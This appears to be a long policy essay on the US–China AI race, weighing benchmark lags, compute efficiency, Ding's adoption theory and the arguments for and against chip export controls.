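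How the Chinese model Kimi K3 compares with the best American models depends heavily on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten them at front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind in hacking. In a simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The testers also gave the models 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models developed attacks that allowed an attacker to run any code in about 20 cases, while K3 did so in none.

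K3 was thus furthest behind in a skill that matters for the military argument. It still completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, which would have been hard to predict a month earlier from GLM-5.2's average of 11 steps. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the weak cyber results support the accusation of distillation. But the results would look much the same if Moonshot had done less training on this kind of task.

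### Why the measured gap may be wrong

Developers can train their models to do well on public benchmarks, and those behind the frontier may have done so more aggressively. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about two months behind the frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, and about eight months behind on CAISI's tests. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some were not public. One of these, PortBench, asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it, Claude Opus 4.6 60% and GPT-5.5 78%.

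On three sets of mathematics problems, all three models scored between 92% and 100%, so these tests were too easy to show a large gap. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, citing Stanford's AI Index. This figure may also understate the gap, since a small difference in scores can still take many months to close.

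An analysis on LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that open models lag almost twice as far behind as the public ones indicate. Epoch AI's four-month lag would then be nearly eight months. The measurements also leave out unreleased models, and an American laboratory may be using a much better model internally than the one it sells.

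Some errors make the gap look larger than it is. People who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies for Chinese models to keep the questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up for them. A lag on benchmarks may also make little difference in ordinary use. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic most of its growth.

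Overall, six to eight months seems a better estimate than four, because the stricter tests and the less public ones mostly give longer lags.

All these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. That catch-up time could be much longer than the past lag if the follower is short of chips, or shorter if the leader's methods have leaked. It matters more for domination, but nobody can measure it yet.

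### The two effects of cheaper AI

Each year, better algorithms and chips make it cheaper to train a model with a given ability. This does not necessarily let followers catch up with the leader. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that efficiency has two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a given ability, while the performance effect lets every developer, including the leader, train a more capable model with the compute it already has.

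Suppose the leader trains with 100 units of compute and the follower with 10. A new method then makes training ten times as efficient. The follower can now build the leader's old model, which used to take 100 units. This is the access effect. But the leader can now build a model that would have taken 1,000 units, so it still has ten times as much effective compute as the follower.

If the leader found the method, it is also the only one to benefit until the follower learns of it. Epoch AI notes that some innovations, such as the Transformer, save more compute at larger scales, which further favours the leader.

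The remaining difference matters more for some uses than for others. Once a model translates well enough for a customer, a better one is worth little extra, so the follower has effectively caught up for that use. But when one side attacks a network and the other defends it, the side with the better model may win even if both models are very good. The access effect therefore does more to spread the economic benefits of AI than to remove a military advantage.

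Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms became a hundred times more efficient in four years, or ten times every two years. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need two years to match the leader's present model through efficiency gains alone. It would need about 13 months if its compute also grew two and a half times a year, roughly in line with world sales of AI chips. Both figures assume that the follower learns every new method immediately, yet the measured lag is shorter than either. Distillation could explain some of the difference, as could benchmarks that overstate the follower's abilities or a gap of less than tenfold in the compute used for individual models.

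### Could a lead of months be decisive?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and led the AI 2027 scenario, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a short lead could be decisive even if AI progress took years instead of days. Aschenbrenner later argued similarly that a lead matters because of how much the leader invents before others catch up. If progress were ten times as fast as today, he reasoned, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at today's pace.

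The argument assumes that copying takes as long as before while everything else speeds up. But the followers will have AI too, and their agents could read papers, reconstruct methods and fix failed training runs much faster than people do. Suppose that half of a six-month lag goes on research and engineering, and the other half on the training run itself. (Epoch AI also uses three months as an example of how long a run might take.) With the leader working at ten times today's pace, the results would be:

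| What speeds up for the follower | Lag | Leader's progress in that time, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months | 5 years |
| Research, threefold | 4 months | 3 years 4 months |
| Research, tenfold | 3.3 months | 2 years 9 months |
| Research and training, tenfold | 18 days | 6 months |

In the last case, the lead gives no more advantage than it does today. The middle cases look more likely, because the follower would use agents several months behind the leader's, and fewer of them if it had fewer chips.

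In the middle cases, however, a training run that still takes the follower three months may also take the leader three months, and the leader could then hardly progress ten times as fast. The lead grows in value only if something holds back the follower more than the leader. A shortage of chips would do this. So would secrecy, because a leader that used its best models only internally would prevent rivals from distilling them and hide the fact that a new method worked. Kokotajlo's conclusion is therefore plausible for a leader with much more compute and tight security, but much less plausible for one whose only advantage is that it started first.

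Theft could threaten even a leader of the first kind. Copying a model's weights takes no longer when the model is more advanced, so one theft could erase a several-year lead in a day. The thief would soon fall behind again unless it could repeat the theft or improve the model as quickly as its owner.

### Does AI resemble weapons that became harder to copy?

Military history gives a reason to doubt that imitation is always easy. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, by Andrea and Mauro Gilli (*International Security*, 2018/19), compares two cases. Before the First World War, Germany matched Britain's new *Dreadnought* battleship within a few years. A century later, China struggled to match the American F-22 fighter, even with the help of globalisation and cyber espionage. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service about 12 years after the F-22, and the Gillis doubted that it was as good.

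They attribute the change to complexity. A modern fighter has so many interacting parts that a small mistake in one can ruin others. Much of the knowledge of how to avoid such mistakes exists only in the experience of engineers and their organisations, so stolen plans do not contain it. China could therefore get more information than Germany ever had and still find its weapon harder to build than Germany did.

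A trained AI model is much easier to copy than a fighter jet. A copy of its weights works as well as the original, even if the owner of the copy has no idea how to train such a model. Building a frontier model from scratch is more like building a fighter, since it requires unwritten know-how, many failed experiments and a large industrial base. But several Chinese companies already have enough of that know-how to follow within months, so the barrier the Gillis describe is much lower for AI.

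The barrier to copying is far higher for the equipment that AI depends on. ASML's lithography machines closely fit the Gillis' account, because building them takes parts from many specialised suppliers and decades of experience.

Their account also applies to the weapons that would use AI. A system for tracking submarines needs satellites, underwater drones, reliable communications and trained crews as well as a model. A rival that obtained the model might take many years to copy the rest, but the leader would also have to build those parts first.

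## Does power go to the country that invents AI or the one that uses it best?

A country whose firms and armed forces hardly used frontier AI would gain little power from inventing it, even if rivals could not copy it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that past shifts in economic power came from adoption more than invention. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he had studied earlier industrial revolutions for lessons about AI, and that all of the evidence contradicted the usual explanation, which credits invention.

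That explanation is the leading-sector theory, in which a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries and earning near-monopoly profits from them. A government that accepts this theory will fund cutting-edge research, train a small number of outstanding experts and try to stop its inventions from leaking abroad.

Ding looks instead at general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable. Adapting such a technology to each industry takes decades and many engineers of ordinary ability. A country with schools and training systems that produce those engineers (Ding calls these systems "skill infrastructure") spreads the technology faster, which raises productivity across its whole economy.

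Using a technology across many industries can add more to an economy than dominating a new one. If a new industry makes up 3% of an economy and doubles its output, the economy grows by 3%. If a general-purpose technology raises output by only 10%, but in industries that make up 80% of the economy, the economy grows by 8%.

### Three industrial revolutions

Leading-sector theory attributes Britain's lead in the first industrial revolution to its textile mills and steam engines, while Ding attributes it to the spread of machinery through many trades. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a review roundtable, describes how British associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. Mechanics' institutes taught working people in night lectures.

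In the second industrial revolution, Germany had the top chemists and dominated the chemical industry, yet the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. American manufacturers used machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another, and applied basic chemical processes widely. Their productivity surged in the late nineteenth century.

Japan's challenge in the 1980s is the most useful case, because the two theories predict different outcomes. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other new industries, so the leading-sector theory implies that Japan should have overtaken the United States, but it didn't. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* explains, American employers used computers more widely, helped by a broad base of software engineers and computer scientists. American productivity then boomed in the 1990s.

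David Kang, a contributor to the roundtable, objects that Japan had too few people to catch up, whatever it did with computers. Ding replies that Japan came close in the early 1990s, with total output at 71% of the American level and output per person at about 85%. But Ding also says that Japan had about half as many people as America, which at 85% of the output per person would make its economy only a little over 40% as large. The 71% and 85% figures therefore cannot come from the same measure. The 71% probably reflects the strong yen of those years. Kang's objection is stronger than Ding allows, at least on whether Japan could have matched the United States in total size.

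Kang also blames Japan's failure to reform its economy, which grew by less than 1% a year between 1990 and 2019. Slow adoption of computers may have contributed to this low growth, but how much is unclear from this case.

### What would count against Ding's theory

Ding's theory would be seriously weakened if a country overtook its rivals by dominating a few industries while adopting new technology slowly elsewhere, or if a great power adopted a general-purpose technology fastest and still fell behind. Small countries that adopt quickly, such as Singapore, aren't counterexamples, because the theory is about states that are already large.

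This test is hard to run fairly when scholars classify the cases after the outcomes are known. In the roundtable, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen complain that Ding does not specify in advance which training systems work. He concedes this, and says that the form of training has changed from night lectures to computer science degrees while its purpose has stayed the same. But if scholars can recognise good skill infrastructure only by its success, no case could contradict the theory.

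Daniel Drezner makes a similar complaint, that general-purpose technologies are hard to identify before they have transformed anything. Ding points to work by Sergio Petralia, who counts how many different classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. This at least lets researchers make a prediction before they know the outcome.

Ding also tests part of his theory on a larger group of countries by comparing their software engineering skills with their use of computers. This adds evidence for the link between training and adoption, but the link between adoption and national power still rests on a handful of historical cases. Wei and Solingen ask whether the causation might sometimes be reversed, with wars and ambitious governments driving adoption.

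### Why better models do not immediately change how people work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), and name Ding as an influence. They do not expect AI progress to stall. They expect its effects to be slow and gradual even if models keep improving quickly, because people and organisations change at their own pace. Narayanan, in a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, separates four stages:

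| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same approaches |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | People build simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users have to learn, and some uses are risky |
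| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

His historical example of the last stage is the electrification of factories. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove the machines. The large gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work.

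Even a very useful technology with many users has little effect on a national economy if people use it for only a small share of their working hours. Narayanan notes that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He estimates that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people got about a quarter more done in the hours when they used it.

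He and Kapoor also argue that AI often speeds up work that was not the bottleneck. Suppose a company needs ten weeks to get a product approved, one to draft the application and nine to wait for officials. An AI system that drafts instantly would shorten the process by 10%, and a much better model would not shorten it further.

Slow adoption may even hold back invention. According to Narayanan, developers have largely used up what models can learn from the internet, so AI now needs to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades on the road. If so, a country that uses AI widely would gain more experience for improving it. RAND's model includes this feedback from deployment to technology.

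### Armed forces have to adapt too

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that whether armies and navies adopt an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much they must change to use it. Some forces can afford a new weapon but cannot reorganise to use it, since the change may threaten the branches whose officers run the service. Britain built the first true aircraft carrier, but by the Second World War the American and Japanese navies had learned to use carriers more effectively.

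For AI, the organisational change is probably the harder part. An air force can buy a system that proposes targets in seconds, but it gains little speed if each proposal still goes through the old chain of approval. To use the system fully, commanders would have to delegate decisions, retrain staff and accept new kinds of error. A country with slightly worse models but a more adaptable military could therefore gain more military power from AI than its rival.

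Good equipment also does not guarantee that a country gets what it wants. The Internet Governance Project, a research group critical of chip controls, points to the war in Iran, where the United States had better chips, aircraft and intelligence but could neither force the government to surrender nor keep the Strait of Hormuz open.

### How widely do the United States and China use AI?

The share of American firms using AI rose steadily from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026, according to the US Census Bureau's survey. The European Central Bank surveyed more than 5,000 euro-area firms in late 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that 27% of them did not use AI, 33% used it infrequently, 31% moderately and only 7% significantly. The two surveys ask different questions, so the results do not show that European firms are far ahead. The European figures are more informative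 because they separate occasional from heavy use. The European firms most often named a lack of AI skills as the main barrier, which fits Ding's emphasis on training.

Microsoft estimates that the share of people worldwide using generative AI rose only from 15.1% in the first half of 2025 to 16.3% in the second.

Estimates of AI's economic effect differ widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Anthropic estimated in late 2025 that existing models could raise American labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year, which would add up to almost 20% over a decade. The difference between the two measures is too small to explain the gap. Anthropic extrapolated from how people use Claude, so its figure depends heavily on how many others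 will use AI in the same way.

China has made AI adoption a national goal. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% uptake of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the latest five-year plan relies on productivity to help offset a shrinking workforce, and the government holds events such as robot-fighting tournaments to build public trust in new technology. These plans and efforts give little evidence of how much Chinese firms have changed their work.

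Chinese factories have a much stronger record with machines. They installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Many robots repeat programmed movements and need no advanced AI. The figure is evidence that Chinese manufacturers can reorganise production around new equipment, but weaker evidence that Chinese offices will do the same with software.

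Ding expects the United States to have the advantage in adopting AI. In his book, he finds that China lags in software engineering skills and in firms' use of digital technology, though it does well on counts of patents and scientific papers. In Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he again argues that the race depends more on implementation than on innovation. His preferred measure of power combines the size of an economy with its efficiency, and China is still far behind on efficiency. It has four times as many people as the United States and an economy about 65% as large, so it produces roughly a sixth as much per person.

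Kang is more optimistic about China. He cites a figure from Ding's own book that attributes 78% of Chinese growth between 1978 and 2007 to productivity gains. A country that raised its productivity for three decades, largely by adopting foreign technology, may well be able to do it again.

Public resistance could slow adoption in the United States. Ding notes that the benefits of spreading a technology are scattered among many people, who have little reason to organise, whereas supporting a leading industry benefits a few obvious winners. Opponents of AI may be easier to organise than the many people who would benefit from it. Americans are more pessimistic than people in many other countries about what AI will do to their economy, and some state governments are resisting new data centres.

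### Why AI agents might be different

People who expect the inventor to win can accept this history and still argue that AI agents break the pattern. A sufficiently capable agent could join a company as a remote employee does, using the same documents and software and reporting to the same manager. The company would not need to redesign the job or wait for a new generation of engineers. The agent could also help redesign the next job, whereas an electric motor could not rearrange a factory. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is unique because it could replace workers and spread by copying itself. Ding does not address this question in his response to the roundtable.

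The argument is strong for jobs that people already do entirely on computers. But today's agents still need supervision, and replacing workers one at a time may resemble the first stage of electrification, when factories installed electric motors but kept the old belts. A company could replace its whole drafting department with agents and still wait nine weeks for approval. Removing that delay would require new rules, or officials willing to let agents decide.

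A separate argument is that a country could gain power from inventing AI without wide adoption across its economy. Only one laboratory has to adopt agents to start the AI research feedback loop, and its staff are probably the best-prepared users in the world. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading about a quarter in six months, while the share of American firms using AI at all rose by only a few percentage points over roughly the same period. If the loop produced a superhuman hacker, a small government unit could use it without reorganising the army.

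This is the most serious challenge to Ding's theory, because it describes a way to gain power that does not depend on national productivity. It covers only some kinds of power, though, because new weapons and machines still depend on factories. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so improving its design would not remove them. They admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

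Inventors of AI may also have more control over users than inventors of earlier technologies did. A factory that bought an electric motor could keep running it after a quarrel with the supplier, but most users of a closed AI model rent it, and the developer can cut them off. Wei and Solingen say Ding's account leaves out this kind of dependence on foreign platforms. Open-weight models remove much of the dependence, as long as they stay within months of the best closed models and the user has enough chips to run them.

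A shortage of chips could slow the adoption of AI as well as its invention. This complicates the Internet Governance Project's argument, which draws on Ding's theory, that denying chips to China is misguided because adoption matters more than being first.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

The clearest test would compare firms that put agents into existing jobs with similar firms that also reorganise the work. If the first group soon finished as much extra work as the second, agents would have removed the delay that Ding's argument depends on. If the first group's staff produced many more drafts, analyses and lines of code but few more finished products, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about where the obstacles lie. Researchers should count finished work and hours of use, because the number of firms that have tried AI is a poor measure of either.

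Researchers could check whether models at AI laboratories improve faster for a given amount of compute as AI agents take over more of the research. If that acceleration lasted, it would favour the country that invents AI, even if the rest of the economy had barely changed.

Comparing whole countries will take longer. If the United States kept the better models while China used AI more widely, Ding's theory would predict faster productivity growth from AI in China. Economists would then have to separate that effect from other causes of growth, including China's ability to catch up by adopting older technology. Low productivity gains today do not disprove the theory, since Ding expects a long delay. In March 2026 Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, said that the effects of generative AI had not really begun to show in American productivity, and that nobody would know for years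 what had caused the recent improvement.

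## What is the case for restricting chips, and what are the main objections?

A shortage of chips would hold China back whether power goes to the country that invents AI or to the one that uses it best.

The case for restricting chips is that governments can control them more easily than researchers or ideas, because only a few companies make them. A country that gets fewer chips improves its AI more slowly and can run fewer agents. If the restrictions hold while AI becomes powerful enough to change the balance between states, the leading country keeps its lead when it matters most. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

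### A world with one leading power or two

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay Amodei published in January 2025, makes the best-known version of the case. DeepSeek had just released R1, and many people took its low training cost as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year. He also judged DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, to be roughly as good as the American models would have been at half their training cost. By these figures, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier, so he considered its low cost normal.

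He also argued that cheaper training does not reduce demand for chips. In his example, $10 million buys a model that solves 40% of important coding tasks, and $100 million buys one that solves 60%. If a new method doubles efficiency, the 60% model costs only $50 million, but a company that wants the best model will still spend $100 million to get an even better one.

Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, both countries would have such AI, but he doubted that the balance would last, because China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and has a large industrial base. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. They might then use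 it to build better AI and turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He believed that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting the chips.

In late 2026, China's best models are only about six to eight months behind, but the country has received about a tenth of the compute added since 2022, so it can run far fewer copies of them. This fits neither of the situations Amodei contrasts. His contrast works best if a country needs some minimum number of chips to have powerful AI at all, and distillation and open-weight models make such a threshold less likely.

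A newer paper from his company Anthropic, *2028* (2026), argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening the controls and stopping distillation. It cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The ratio is already about seven to one, so it seems unlikely that the extra compute alone would double or triple the lead, and so much of the gain would have to come from stopping distillation.

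### What the controls are supposed to achieve

Supporters often combine several aims, and a policy can achieve one while failing at another.

| Aim | Test of success |
|---|---|
| Keep advanced chips from the Chinese military | Military laboratories and units cannot get the compute they need. |
| Preserve an American commercial lead | American companies keep their technical edge and their customers. |
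| Prevent Chinese dominance | In the critical years, China cannot run enough capable agents to overpower its rivals. |
| Buy time for safety | American developers have a lead and spend part of it on making AI safer. |

The military aim may be the hardest to achieve, even though it sounds modest. In NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), Gregory Allen said that billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China, and that some were at military AI research organisations. Even if the controls cut China's total supply by 90%, its armed forces could take what they needed from the rest. But the same cut might stop China from running tens of millions of AI agents.

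The commercial aim can conflict with all the others, since every sale the government blocks costs an American company revenue. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, considers the controls a failure because he judges them by whether they preserve America's technological lead. Castro (2026) accepts in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that they have delayed Chinese projects, which is the purpose of the policy for people who only want to buy time.

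Amodei says in a footnote that he wants to prevent military dominance without denying China the benefits of AI in science and medicine. But the same chips can be used for both, so a limit strict enough to hold back China's weapons research would also hold back its search for new drugs, unless American companies supplied the medical AI.

### Whether powerful AI is near

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues that a strict blockade makes sense only if superintelligence is close and requires the best chips, because a delay of a few years could then give the United States a permanent advantage. If AI improves slowly, it says, the controls mostly hand the world's largest chip market to Chinese suppliers. The commentary, published in February, claimed that scaling seemed to have "hit a wall" and that leading models had become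 hard to tell apart.

That claim soon looked outdated. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. AI progress had clearly not stopped, although this does not establish that superintelligence is near.

Brookings' conditional argument could still be right if progress slows later. It draws on a framework by Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who previously built AI systems for the government. Their *Foreign Affairs* essay (also available as Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) recommends the strictest controls if superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, and China is racing for it. But it also finds controls valuable without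 superintelligence if rivals have trouble catching up, a case Brookings leaves out. A government might reasonably want to slow an adversary's progress on hacking tools or autonomous drones even if AI never surpasses people in general ability.

### Whether chips are the right bottleneck

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips will not remain a reliable point of control because smugglers evade the rules, better algorithms reduce the compute a developer needs, and a country's success depends increasingly on how widely it uses AI.

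On smuggling, Amodei replies that a country could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, which he valued at around $1 billion, so a million similar chips would cost about $20 billion. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, adds in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) that smuggled chips tend to arrive in small, irregular batches, which makes it harder to build large systems from them. But US prosecutors have since alleged that a single scheme diverted servers worth $2.5 billion, so smugglers may operate on a larger scale than Amodei assumed.

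Better algorithms help the leader too, because it can run them on more chips. Anthropic also argues that finding them takes compute, since developers have to test many ideas. These arguments are convincing about who will have the best model, but less so about dangerous abilities that only require a model to reach a fixed level. Once a rival's model is good enough to help design a weapon, the rival can use it for that even if the leader has a better one.

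Chatham House's point about adoption is also a reason for China to want chips. The think tank proposes keeping the export controls and adding other measures, including limits on the compute available for training and checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud. It disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long chips can serve as a bottleneck. In a later interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei agreed that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, but he considered this almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030.

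### Nvidia's argument for selling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Chinese developers who buy Nvidia chips write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which makes it hard to switch. If they cannot buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei, which can use the revenue to improve its chips and later sell them abroad. In remarks prepared for Congress in December 2026, Huang compared this with 5G networks and warned against ceding leadership in AI infrastructure to China, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He accepts some limits. IBTimes UK's *We Cannot Make the Same Mistake* reports that he wants the United States to get the most advanced chips first and to have more of them than any other country.

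FDD replies that China had decided to become self-sufficient in chips long before the controls. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and included chips in its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year. This weakens the claim that the controls created China's chip programme, but they may still have sped the programme up by giving Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia.

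FDD also doubts that China would allow a lasting dependence on American chips. Recent sales give this view some support. EconoTimes reports that Chinese restrictions kept Nvidia from selling all the H200s, a powerful older model, that it had American licences to sell. Castro mentions similar resistance but blames the controls for convincing China that American supplies were unreliable, an explanation that also fits China's behaviour.

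Even if China became dependent on American chips, the United States would gain limited leverage, because a buyer keeps its chips after sales stop. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute estimated in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) that the American chips already in China could sustain companies' current operations for another six to twelve months. The larger problem would come when they needed more chips to train their next flagship models. A supplier that rents out compute has much more leverage. Amodei told ChinaTalk that an American provider could cut off a Chinese customer immediately, although he wants to stop large-scale rentals too.

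Nvidia and Anthropic both have money at stake. Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion, and Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of its Hopper data-centre products there in the quarter before it stopped those shipments in November 2026. Anthropic gains if its Chinese competitors are short of chips. Sullivan and Feldman support controls but acknowledge that these rules have raised the value of American AI companies. Sullivan also helped make the policy he is defending. Castro's think tank receives some of its funding from corporations.

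Amodei denies trying to manipulate the chip market. Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025) reports him saying that Anthropic takes the same position at every layer of the technology. It also refuses to sell its models to any firm that is majority-owned from China, wherever the firm operates. This costs Anthropic some revenue, which suggests that his concern is sincere, though the company still has a commercial interest in chip restrictions.

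### China's objections and its leverage

The Chinese government argues that the controls abuse the concept of national security and harm trade. When the United States tightened its rules in November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry said the measures undermined market rules and disrupted global chip supply chains, according to the state-run Global Times. Huo Jianguo, who once headed a trade research academy under the ministry, complained that Washington eases restrictions for a while and then revokes the licences. He said Chinese chips could already replace some foreign ones.

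Chen thinks Chinese chips can handle many inference tasks, but that training remains harder because thousands of chips must work together reliably for months. Anthropic claims that in China, mainly officials and state media call the controls futile, while executives at AI companies complain about a lack of compute. Chen's comments partly support the executives, though they were published in the state press.

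China can also retaliate. On 29 September 2025, the US government extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to foreign firms at least half owned by them. On 9 October, China announced new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025), the United States suspended its new rule for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. In exchange, China suspended the October controls and agreed to license exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users.

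China thus persuaded the United States to suspend a major export rule within six weeks of introducing it. The deal left the main restrictions on AI chips in place, so it does not show that China could force their removal. Supporters of the controls can also argue that giving way would encourage more threats, and that it would be better to find other sources of these minerals. But new mines and refineries take years to build, and the period that matters most to Amodei ends by 2030. China would also have more reason to use its leverage if the controls worked so well that it feared falling permanently behind.

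### Racing, cooperation and time for safety

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that competition between the United States and China has impeded an international framework for safe AI. In its account, American policymakers worried in 2021 and 2022 about misuse of advanced AI in general, then shifted their focus to stopping China from reaching AGI first. If China sees the controls as an attempt to keep it in second place, it has little reason to accept limits on its own research and may try harder to catch up.

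Amodei thinks a close race is more dangerous than one in which the United States has a clear lead. He told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were level, neither could risk slowing down, and opponents of American safety laws could correctly warn that China would jump ahead. With a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months making its AI safe and still be in front. He thinks a single law could make all American developers take the same precautions, but that nobody can enforce such a law on both countries. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

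The present lead of six to eight months is too short to use for safety work, because using six months of it would leave almost nothing. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would leave 6 to 18 months, but a government that believes a lead could be decisive may never feel that it has any time to spare. Export controls can create time for safety work, but they don't ensure that anyone uses it that way.

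Anthropic argues that the United States has the best chance of productive talks with China if it negotiates from a position of strength. Amodei has been sceptical of such talks. He understood that an American delegation had found little Chinese interest in AI safety, and he thought only very strong evidence of a shared danger could change that. The lack of interest may have had causes other than the controls, so this episode cannot settle whether they made China less willing to cooperate. Sullivan and Feldman think a shared fear of losing control of superintelligence could lead to an agreement on mutual restraint, but they expect it to be fragile.

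### The risk of American dominance

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei prefers a unipolar world led by the United States and its allies, which resembles the outcome feared in the domination argument. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* rejects the idea that people must choose between American and Chinese domination. Sullivan and Feldman expect many countries would be uneasy if one state had so much power.

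Amodei answers that democracies should share the lead. In his June 2026 essay, he proposes a coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, defend each other and reject AI-powered repression. Other countries could join once they met its standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. He also fears abuse by democratic governments. He wants a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and writes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of the most powerful AI.

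These safeguards are mostly proposals, while the chip controls are already law. Allies that are essential to the chip supply chain would have some influence over the United States, but less if AI helped it learn to replace them. A country outside the coalition would have to trust its members to use their advantage with restraint.

Nuclear deterrence weakens both sides of this dispute. If China's nuclear-armed submarines would stop the United States from dominating the world, American submarines should also stop China. Anyone who dismisses the danger of American dominance because of deterrence must therefore give up much of the case for controls as a guard against Chinese dominance. Controls would still have their narrower military and safety aims.

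### Two assumptions that change the verdict

Sullivan and Feldman's framework makes it possible to compare the controls under different assumptions. The table covers the cases in which China is racing for the frontier:

| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence is achievable** | The case is strongest, and they would tighten controls as far as governments can enforce them. | Controls become almost useless if China has good chips of its own, but still buy time if it relies on distillation, theft or shared know-how. |
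| **AI progress levels off** | Controls still slow China, but the United States must avoid hindering the spread of its own AI abroad. | Controls bring less benefit and might even weaken America in the competition for users. |

The case for export controls depends partly on whether AI progress will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time. It also depends on timing, because most of the controls' benefits come early and many of their drawbacks come later. The controls reduce China's compute while it still relies on foreign technology, but may leave it with a stronger chip industry once it no longer does. If very capable AI arrives by 2030, the United States could gain a large advantage before the drawbacks become serious. If it arrives in 2040, China may by then have the chips it needs and an industry that sells them to the rest of the world.

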